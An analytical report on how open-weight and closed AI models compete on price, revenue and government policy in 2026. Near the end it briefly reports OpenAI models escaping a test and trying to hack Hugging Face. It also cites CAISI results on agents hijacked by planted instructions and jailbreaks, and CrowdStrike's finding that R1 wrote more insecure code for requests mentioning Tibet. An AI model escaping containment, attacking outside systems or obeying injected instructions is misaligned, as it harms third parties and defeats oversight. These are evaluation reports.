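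It is harder to tell whether closed models' revenue grew in August. Their share of spending fell from 91.4% in July to 86%, so their revenue grew only if total spending rose by more than 6%. Because the average token was 23.2% cheaper, customers would have had to use about 38% more tokens. Volume had grown by 29% in June and 59% in July, so August's growth could have been above or below 38%.

The average price fell mainly because customers moved to cheaper models. Vercel calculated that if customers had kept June's mix of models in July, the average price would have stayed about the same. The August figures imply that the average price of a closed-model token rose about 5%. That estimate is rough because Vercel revises its data. It has since raised the open-weight share for April from 11% to 13%, and Kitson describes August's price fall as the third in a row, although Vercel first reported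 June as flat.

### What the gateway misses

Vercel values every request at the developer's list price rather than at what the customer paid, partly because some customers bring their own API keys and settle the bill elsewhere. Large customers often negotiate discounts. If closed developers gave everyone 25% off and open-weight developers gave no discount, the open-weight share of August spending would be 18% instead of 14%. Discounts on repeated input could also affect the share, since coding agents resend so much text. Databricks, which publishes a similar index for thousands of large companies, prices repeated input at the lower rate sellers charge for it. Vercel mentions no such adjustment in its notes on its method.

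Vercel's count of open-weight use was also narrow, at least through July. It included only four developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). It left out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true open-weight share was higher.

The customers are not typical either, since they chose a service built for switching models. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on Vercel's gateway, or about a fifth of spending there on Anthropic's models. Among businesses that use the corporate-card company Ramp, it accounted for only 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*.

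Most AI use never passes through a gateway. Large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through their usual cloud company, and many programmers use Claude Code on a subscription. Leaving out this traffic makes closed developers look smaller than they are, but a lot of open-weight use is missing too. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks AI was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day in early November on customised models alone, while Vercel's whole gateway handles tens of trillions a month. Amazon and Microsoft also host open-weight models, but Lambert has not seen either company publish separate figures for them, and companies that run models on their own machines don't report their use.

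OpenRouter's users differ from Vercel's and include many hobbyists. Open-weight models already handled about a third of its tokens in late 2025, and more than half of that traffic was role-play. By August 2026, open-weight models held most of the top ten places in its ranking by tokens. This ranking is a poor guide to revenue, because a cheap model used for long conversations can rank above an expensive one on which companies spend much more in total.

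### Counting companies instead of tokens

Ramp can see which businesses pay for AI through its cards and invoices. Model-serving platforms sell access to many models, including open-weight ones. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI paid for such a platform in July, up from 4.5% in January. The established labs gained far more customers over the same period. Anthropic's share of businesses was 34.4% in April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. It reached 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

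Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* calls the measure an "imperfect proxy" for the use of open-source and Chinese models. Some platforms also sell closed models, and a business that rents K3 through its usual cloud account or runs its own copy may not show up. The index mostly covers American companies and counts a firm that spends $50 the same as one that spends $5 million. Ramp found that the firms using these platforms were concentrated among the heaviest users of AI, so they probably account for more than 6.1% of the tokens Ramp's customers buy.

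Other counts of users give higher figures. Vercel found that about one in eight of its enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June, this time including Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. SlashData's survey of developers found a far higher share, but it counts a developer who uses a small model to sort emails even if their employer spends nearly all of its AI budget on Claude. Many developers use open-weight models for something, but few companies have moved most of their spending to them.

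Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, is more worried about the labs' prospects than the adoption figures suggest. *Cracks in the AI Thesis* argues that those prospects depend on businesses spending more and more on the best models, and that cheaper models and the weak uptake of Fable 5 threaten this growth in spending. The effective price Ramp's customers paid per token had fallen 41% since March. But Kharazian also wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, Nolan reports.

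### Cheap models for easy work

The split between usage and money is clearest in coding agents. In May, DeepSeek handled 49% of the tokens that coding agents used on Vercel's gateway and received 4% of the spending, while Anthropic handled 28% and received 70%. Programmers therefore paid, on average, about 31 times as much for an Anthropic token as for a DeepSeek token.

One reason is that a coding project includes jobs of different difficulty. An agent may read 50 files to find the three that matter, write routine tests and then redesign how a payment system handles errors. A cheap model can do the reading and the tests, and a programmer will soon notice if a test doesn't run. A mistake in the payment system could cost far more than the tokens. Routing lets the company pay for the better model only for the redesign.

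Most applications that send more than a million requests through Vercel's gateway use at least 11 different models. Spending per token is highest in work where errors have serious consequences. In June, agents that do back-office work such as processing records accounted for 5% of the gateway's tokens but 14% of the spending. Consumer applications accounted for 43% of the tokens and 26% of the spending.

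Customers divide their work between closed models in the same way. In the first half of September, OpenAI's two most expensive models on the gateway, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, handled 27% of the company's tokens there and brought in 71% of its revenue, measured at list prices. Its cheaper Luna and Nano models handled more than twice as many tokens as Astra and Sol but brought in about a ninth as much revenue. Much of the difference between token share and spending share therefore comes from model size and has little to do with whether anyone can download the models.

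Difficulty does not explain everything, however. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied API use on OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure and found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. If customers cared only about test scores and price, few would buy the closed ones. Some customers may distrust Chinese developers, need a particular security certificate or have found weaknesses that the tests miss. Others may not have compared models yet. This last explanation is less convincing for Vercel's customers, who change models often but still gave Anthropic nearly two thirds of their spending.

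### What GLM-5.2 and K3 changed

Until July, open-weight models gained tokens on the gateway but very little money, in large part because of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. It launched in the spring at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, which Vercel said was 20 to 50 times cheaper than comparable Anthropic models. At that price, a model can handle a fifth of all traffic and account for very little of the spending.

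GLM-5.2 and K3 were the first open-weight models on the gateway to handle a lot of work at a much higher price. Vercel calculates that they earned more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 went on sale through Z.ai's API on 16 June at about a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and its daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. Moonshot's K3 arrived a month later and was the eighth most used model on the gateway by the end of July. Moonshot and Z.ai together accounted for more than 90% of the rise in open-weight models' share of spending that month.

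The size of requests to K3 suggests that customers were using it for agents working through long tasks, which they had mostly given to closed models before. Each request contained about twelve times as many tokens as one to the older Kimi K2.5, and by the end of July K3's requests were as large as those to Opus 4.8.

Vercel says demand for K3 was "new rather than diverted", because use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly. That suggests little of K3's use came from those models, but customers could still have moved work from Claude or GPT. The published figures do not track individual teams from one model to another. Either way, customers are willing to pay an open-weight developer more for a model that can do harder work. Moonshot received 2.3% of spending through the gateway in July, four times its share in June.

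### Which closed developers lose revenue

Google has lost the most on Vercel's gateway. Its share of tokens fell from 24% in June to 10.7% in July, which works out at a 29% fall in its volume even though the gateway was growing fast. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants. Google also accounted for most of the fall in the four largest American labs' share of spending, from 95% to 89%, but DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved. When work moves from a cheap closed model to an even cheaper open-weight one, most of the revenue the first developer loses doesn't go to the second, because customers save it or spend it on something else.

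Anthropic has been less exposed because it sells few cheap models. In July its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. In August many cost-conscious customers switched to a cheaper Anthropic model, although Vercel had thought the high prices left them no choice but to leave the company. Anthropic kept these customers but earned less per token. Nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back on it, and more of them switched to the new Opus 5, which costs about half as much, than to any other model.

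A company can also move work away from a closed developer without a gateway recording it. In August, Thomson Reuters announced that it would move document-review tasks from Claude to a model it had adapted from Qwen, Nolan reports. Losing one such customer matters little to Anthropic, but losing its largest customers could seriously damage its business. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that two customers provided around a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of the year.

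So far Anthropic's total revenue shows no general loss. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, and the company told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis. Growth slowed from about 147% the quarter before. Customers choosing cheaper models may explain some of that, but no company can keep growing by 147% a quarter for long. OpenAI's revenue is less clear. The *Financial Times* put it closer to $50 billion a year than the widely reported $70 billion. Both are monthly figures multiplied by twelve, and Patience warns that the labs calculate them differently.

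Patience argues that open-weight models can limit what closed developers charge without winning much of the market. A customer who could do a job with K3 at 30% of the price can ask why Fable 5 costs so much more, even if they never switch. Kharazian likewise thinks Fable 5 reached the limit of what businesses will pay when a cheaper model is good enough. Nolan notes that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic.

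But the limit seems to depend on what customers get for the extra money. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on Vercel's gateway on 3 September at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI models, and its share stayed near that level in the following weeks. Fable 5.1, which had gone on sale two days before Astra at the same price, took in less than half as much over its first 12 days as Astra did. So far, closed developers have responded to cheap competition mainly by adding cheaper models, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, while keeping prices high for their best ones.

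Models' short commercial lives also help closed developers. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks. If a closed model's traffic peaks at launch and then halves every six weeks, the model will have received about 87% of its lifetime traffic by the time an equally good open-weight model arrives four months later. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because real models often take a few weeks to reach their peak, as K3 did. The closed developer still loses little when the open-weight model arrives, provided it has a better model to sell next.

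### What investors thought

Two studies look at how financial markets reacted when developers released open models. Taboga's study of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 compares share prices before and after each release. R1 caused Nvidia's shares to fall by 17% on 27 January 2025, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value. Investors apparently feared that good models would soon need far fewer chips, but they were wrong, at least about the next year and a half. By August 2026 Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96 billion.

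The sharp falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares after K3 suggest that investors expected it to take business from other open-weight developers. The study covers only two releases. It also cannot show whether investors expected K3 to take business from Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither company was publicly traded.

Björkegren's paper on market beliefs measured long-term US bond yields, the interest that investors demand for lending over many years. Earlier research had found that yields fell around the release of a set of mostly closed models. Björkegren added open-weight releases and found that yields rose after those. Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. But bond yields also respond to inflation figures, central banks and wars, and there have been few major releases to average over. Yields can also rise either because investors expect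 faster growth or because they see more risk. The result does not show which AI companies will earn the money.

### Paying for the next model

DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan, or about $71 million, in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report by The Information that Nolan summarised. That was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, but Anthropic takes in $71 million in less than half a day. In July, though, DeepSeek handled a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, not far behind Anthropic's 30%.

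DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, so serving a token cost less than a fifth of what the customer paid. That is surprisingly high for a company that is known for very low prices and whose models any host can offer. The company's overall gross margin was 44.6%, and it lost 715 million yuan after research and other costs. If those costs and the overall margin stayed the same, DeepSeek's revenue would have to more than quadruple for it to break even.

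DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August, after the period that these accounts cover, but Vercel's customers did not rush back to closed models. Six days later open-weight models handled 62% of the gateway's tokens, a record at the time, according to a post by Vercel's chief executive quoted in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Customers may, however, have moved from DeepSeek to another open-weight developer. Before the end of August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash at 50 cents per million output tokens. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 64 cents by then, if the company's smallest increase, a factor of 2.3, applied to the model's launch price.

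DeepSeek was also seeking to raise 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from investors, at a valuation of 500 billion yuan. The 50 billion yuan is about 70 times its loss for the first seven months of the year, so the company presumably plans to spend far more on computing power and research. Investors who buy in at that valuation must expect DeepSeek to earn much more from its models than it does now.

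Moonshot wants other companies to sell its models and share the revenue with it. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of what they earned from K3 on their clouds, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarised. If the three clouds sold $1 billion of K3 services, Moonshot could receive up to $300 million without running the chips itself. The companies had yet to agree how to divide the revenue, who could see customers' data and how Moonshot could check the number of tokens sold. A cloud company can refuse and promote another model, but if it wants to offer K3, the licence gives Moonshot a claim that DeepSeek does not have under its MIT licence.

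Zhipu raised money by listing its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2024 it lost almost 3 billion yuan on revenue of about 312 million. A listed company can sell more shares to pay for training, but a competitor's release can suddenly lower its share price. After a 35% fall, like the one that followed K3's release, Zhipu would have to sell 54% more shares to raise the same amount.

In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print advanced chips. Mistral's income from installing and customising models can survive a price war, but it grows only as fast as the company can find and serve customers.

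None of these developers has yet shown that sales of an open-weight model can pay for the next one. DeepSeek's API margin suggests that a developer could do this if it trains cheaply and can keep its prices up. A start-up that needs several hundred million dollars for each new model is in a weaker position, because a rival can publish a better model before the start-up has earned the money back.

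### The companies in between

A gateway doesn't need to own a model or many chips. According to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*, OpenRouter charges roughly 5% of what customers spend on tokens, so it benefits from high token prices as well as high volume. It would earn 50 cents on a million input tokens sent to Fable 5 at $10, and less than 1 cent on the same number sent to V4 Flash at its launch price. Customers would have to send about 70 times as many tokens to V4 Flash to produce the same fee.

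Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter fits its payments business, which already makes money by taking a small percentage of other businesses' sales. OpenRouter gives Stripe a share of what customers spend on models, whichever developer is ahead that month. Stripe can also see which models customers are moving to, which a single developer cannot easily do. But customers can leave a gateway like OpenRouter about as easily as they can change models.

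Larger companies are now competing to choose the model for the customer. Databricks sells a service that selects a model for each coding task. Microsoft has released a small model that routes requests between other models, and Google's new Gemini agent picks between Gemini and Claude according to quality and cost. Patience thinks whoever makes this choice will control the relationship with the customer. If so, a developer could have the best model for a job and still have to persuade Google or Microsoft to use it.

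## What governments want from open-weight models

Companies choose a model mainly for its price and quality. Governments also consider who could cut off access to it, whose political views it reflects and whose chips it needs. The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American open-weight models, and some of its officials want American companies to stop using Chinese ones. China's government promotes its developers' free models abroad, but has drafted controls that could apply to future models. Most other countries use American or Chinese models, or pay to train their own weaker ones.

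### The American plan for open models

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration argued that open models let start-ups avoid depending on a closed provider, and suit businesses and public bodies that cannot send sensitive data to one. It also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become the standard in business and research around the world, so it wanted the leading ones to be American.

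The practical measures were modest. The administration left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights, and it did not offer to pay for a frontier open-weight model. It proposed to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to buy, extend a national programme that lends researchers computers and models, and encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

Sixteen months later, a joint report by two House committees concluded that the country still lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance (House Committee on Homeland Security (2026)). Private companies, including Meta, Amazon and the start-up Reflection AI, have been trying to fill the gap. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection, according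 to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou (2026)).

### The July 2026 debate over Chinese models

Many American companies were already using Chinese weights when Moonshot unveiled K3 in July 2026. Officials had spent the previous year looking for ways to discourage the practice, and K3 revived the effort. The table lists the options Axios reported, as summarised in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), and the outcome of each.

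| Option | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting | Put more Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List | No listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Supply-chain rules | Let the Commerce Department restrict Chinese open models as a security risk | Officials circulated a draft in 2025, but colleagues blocked it |
| Host liability | Make American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and pay if attackers compromised them | Officials proposed an executive order, but it had not gone ahead by July |
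| Security warnings | Advise businesses of the risks | Three security agencies issued a joint advisory in September |
| Procurement rules | Stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models | Congress is considering bills |

Blacklisting a developer doesn't stop anyone from running its open-weight models. The US Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, and downloading a file that the company has published is not an export to it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet American customers quickly took up its GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. A listing does make it harder for a developer to buy American chips, and it may scare off large companies' lawyers.

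Supply-chain rules could go further. The Commerce Department used this kind of authority in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That software needed constant updates from the company, but a downloaded model works without any. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, judged an outright ban on Chinese models nearly impossible to enforce for that reason. Large cloud companies would obey a ban, but a programmer with a copy of the weights under another name might not, and would be hard to find.

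Most supporters of tighter rules were national security officials, who had gained influence after several opponents of regulation left the administration. They cited cybersecurity and the speed of China's progress. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban. Dozens of companies signed the open letter against restrictions.

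Defenders of computer networks had their own reason to oppose a ban, since a closed model's filters may refuse to analyse a live attack because the request looks like hacking. In the same week, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test tried to hack into Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

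In September Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Washington did decline a general ban, and American companies could still use Chinese models freely in early December. But one of Axios' sources had described the real policy as "slower and more durable", with purchasing rules and public pressure gradually making Chinese models a nuisance to use.

### What Congress might require

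The two House committees began their inquiry in April with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, after both companies built products on Chinese models (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)). They later questioned DoorDash. In their November report, the chairmen compared Chinese weights to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

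The comparison is only partly right, because a company that rents K3 through a gateway can replace it far more easily than a carrier can replace its radio masts. Cursor would find it harder to replace Moonshot's weights, because it used most of the computing power for Composer 2 to train on top of them. The chairmen also point out that companies can adapt, rename and pass on a model, so a buyer may not know that a product contains it. Their recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running.

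Two proposals in Congress would restrict what the government itself buys, as Zhou explains. Two House members introduced one of them, the China FIREWALL Act, on 1 October. It would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on them. Agencies would have to remove any they already have, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

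Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply only to the Defense Department, but it defines the banned models more broadly. It names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, and covers "derivative models" that others have made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or distilling those developers' models. Harvey's Tenet and Cursor's Composer 2 would count as derivative models. The distillation clause would be the hardest to enforce, since a model's weights don't show which other models' answers it was trained on. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

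Three broader proposals would regulate frontier models from any country. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

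These rules would probably burden open releases more than closed ones. A regulator can order OpenAI to switch off a service months after launch, but it would have to stop an open-weight model before publication. Liability is also harder to bear for a developer that cannot see who runs its model or how they have changed it. That burden would depend largely on whether the law held the original developer responsible for other people's changes. A Chinese developer could publish without American approval, though American hosts might then have to refuse the model.

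American export law has treated published weights more leniently than private ones. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control once the weights are public. The order against Fable 5 worked within hours because Anthropic ran the model itself.

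### Why China favours open release

China's State Council, its cabinet, made open-source AI part of national policy in its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025. The guidelines call for an open-source system that is open to the world, with projects and tools that have "international influence". They encourage universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and lecturers' assessments. They also aim for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to be in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027. Free models help meet that target because a Chinese factory can adopt one without paying a licence fee or sending its data abroad.

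Chinese officials present the policy to other countries as generosity. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said in March 2026 that China encourages open source so that AI can become an "international public good". The state-run *Global Times* quoted analysts who saw the American debate over K3 as anxiety about losing a monopoly. They also doubted that restrictions could be enforced, since American companies benefit from Chinese models too (Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

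The House committees see a Chinese plan to make other countries dependent. The strongest evidence they cite is from researchers at a Chinese state academy, who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that state funds and subsidised computing power help developers survive heavy losses. But academy researchers do not set policy, and companies like Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish weights anyway. Publishing weights under a permissive licence is also a poor way to bind customers, who can keep using the model without dealing with the company. The stricter licence for K3 better supports the committees' view.

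### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

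The exemption clearly covers Kimi K3, because its weights were public before the draft. A future Kimi model would not be public until Moonshot released it, so the release might need a licence, even if a simplified one. Officials could then delay or refuse a release without announcing a change of policy. They have not stopped releases so far, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro after the ministry announced the draft.

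The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. If Moonshot kept its next model private, it could still sell access from China, but it might need a licence to install the model on Amazon's servers in Ohio. Without one, foreign customers would have to send their data to China to use the model, which many of them chose open weights to avoid.

### Europe's rules and spending

The European Union has its own supplier, Mistral, but none of its governments can match the largest American companies' spending on AI. EU leaders discussed AI in depth for the first time in November 2026. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told them that Europe planned to spend about €30 billion on seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, and needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine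 peace talks team*, 2026). By comparison, Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 and to concentrate on sectors such as health and manufacturing, according to EUbusiness.

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Those that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

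Many of the best-known open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement or limit use above a certain number of users, which would exclude K3 and Muse Spark Open. The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test for dangers, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

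Kimi K2.5, at Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴, is below that line. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for K2.5. If Moonshot trained it on as much text, the total would be

**5.8 × 10²⁴ × 104 ÷ 32 = 1.9 × 10²⁵**

which is well above it. As open-weight models grow, fewer of the strongest ones will escape the full rules.

Companies that retrain a model can also inherit duties. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the developer of a new model if its training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A typical LoRA add-on would use far less than that, but Cursor says its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as went into the Kimi base, which would be far over the limit.

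The EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, calls for more care before open weights are released, because developers can't easily monitor misuse afterwards. Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer, as The Next Web reported. A fine could hurt Mistral or Meta, but it would have little effect on a developer with no business in Europe, and it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

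### India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Countries with smaller budgets have combined local training with models developed elsewhere. India's government set aside about $1.2 billion for AI in 2024 and uses part of it to subsidise computing power. It lent 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips to the start-up Sarvam. In February 2026 Sarvam unveiled models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and it then published the weights. The models handle Indian languages well but are far smaller than K3.

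India also treated a Chinese company's app differently from its model weights. In late January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek's app on office devices. The same week, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers.

South Korea is stricter about what counts as a domestic model. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete to build a national model, with a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in the part of its model that processes images. LG, whose K-EXAONE model has open weights, advanced to the next round.

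Under the rule, teams spend time reproducing what they could download for free, which leaves them less time to work on Korean law or shipbuilding. The government funds this work because it wants engineers who know how to train a model from scratch, and they wouldn't learn that by downloading one.

The United Arab Emirates started from Chinese weights and moved away from them. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen. Its successor, released in January 2026, used the university's own base model. The country also hosts a large data centre project with OpenAI, which depends on American export licences. In November 2025 these licences allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

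### How the US government tests Chinese models

The main official evidence about Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate these models. Its first results, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests.

| Published | Model | Ability | Security |
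|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Agents far easier to hijack than American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | Not covered |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No hijackings with publicly known attacks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute | Hacking only: well behind the best American models | Did not refuse to develop attacks |

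To turn scores into months, CAISI uses much the same method as Epoch AI's index, estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, so that

**chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

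CAISI's eight-month estimate gives equal weight to five areas, and V4 Pro's results varied widely among them. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and narrowly on one of the two science tests. It trailed badly on hacking, on abstract puzzles (46% against 63%) and on PortBench (44% against 60%), where a model rewrites a program in another language. A buyer who doesn't need a model for hacking might find V4 Pro less than eight months behind.

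CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise put that model about six months behind, while the Intelligence Index put it 3.4 months behind. The estimates may differ partly because CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on its questions. On the tests DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro, the model had performed as well as models only two months old.

The hacking results for K3 came out four days before its weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi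 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the network had no active defenders.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 overtook K3 within weeks. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

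### Are the tests fair?

CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win. When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Critics could reasonably ask whether an agency under Lutnick would publish a result that made American models look bad.

In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Seven months later it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests, with V4 Pro's costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

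The comparison of safeguards is more open to criticism. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, but used the American models through their developers' services with the usual misuse filters switched on. This fairly reflects what the public gets, but it doesn't compare the models themselves, because a company hosting GLM-5.2 could add filters too. When CAISI measured ability, it had the American developers switch their filters off, so the American models' hacking scores are higher than an ordinary customer could achieve.

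Small differences in score mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the assessment of K3 published two weeks later. The network test also stopped each model after 100 million tokens, which may disadvantage a model that writes at length before it acts. But neither this variation nor the token limit comes close to explaining a gap of 20 to zero.

A greater problem is that people keep quoting old results. The best-known finding is that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in what they read. When a common jailbreak was used, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That model came out in May 2025, and later Chinese models are not necessarily as insecure. A year later, CAISI tried 31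 published hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and none worked, though the American closed models still resisted purpose-built attacks for longer.

### Risks of the service and risks in the weights

A person who types into DeepSeek's app sends the text to a company that operates under Chinese law and can store the text and may have to hand it over. Several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, banned the app from official devices in early 2025 for such reasons. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server does not send its text to the company, because a file of weights cannot send data by itself. An agent that uses the weights could still send data out if it has access to email, so the hospital has to limit what the agent can reach.

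Censorship in Chinese models persists when others download and run the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models and focus on controlling content. Developers seem to train their models to comply instead of relying only on a filter in the app. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

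Someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to remove censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 questions to answer freely on some 300 censored topics. An API customer could not have done that. But a company has to know what to look for, and few will check how a customer-service model describes the history of Taiwan.

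Insecure code is more worrying for most businesses. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time when given neutral instructions, and 27% of the time when the instructions mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's service could have caused the difference. The company thought the difference was more likely to be a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

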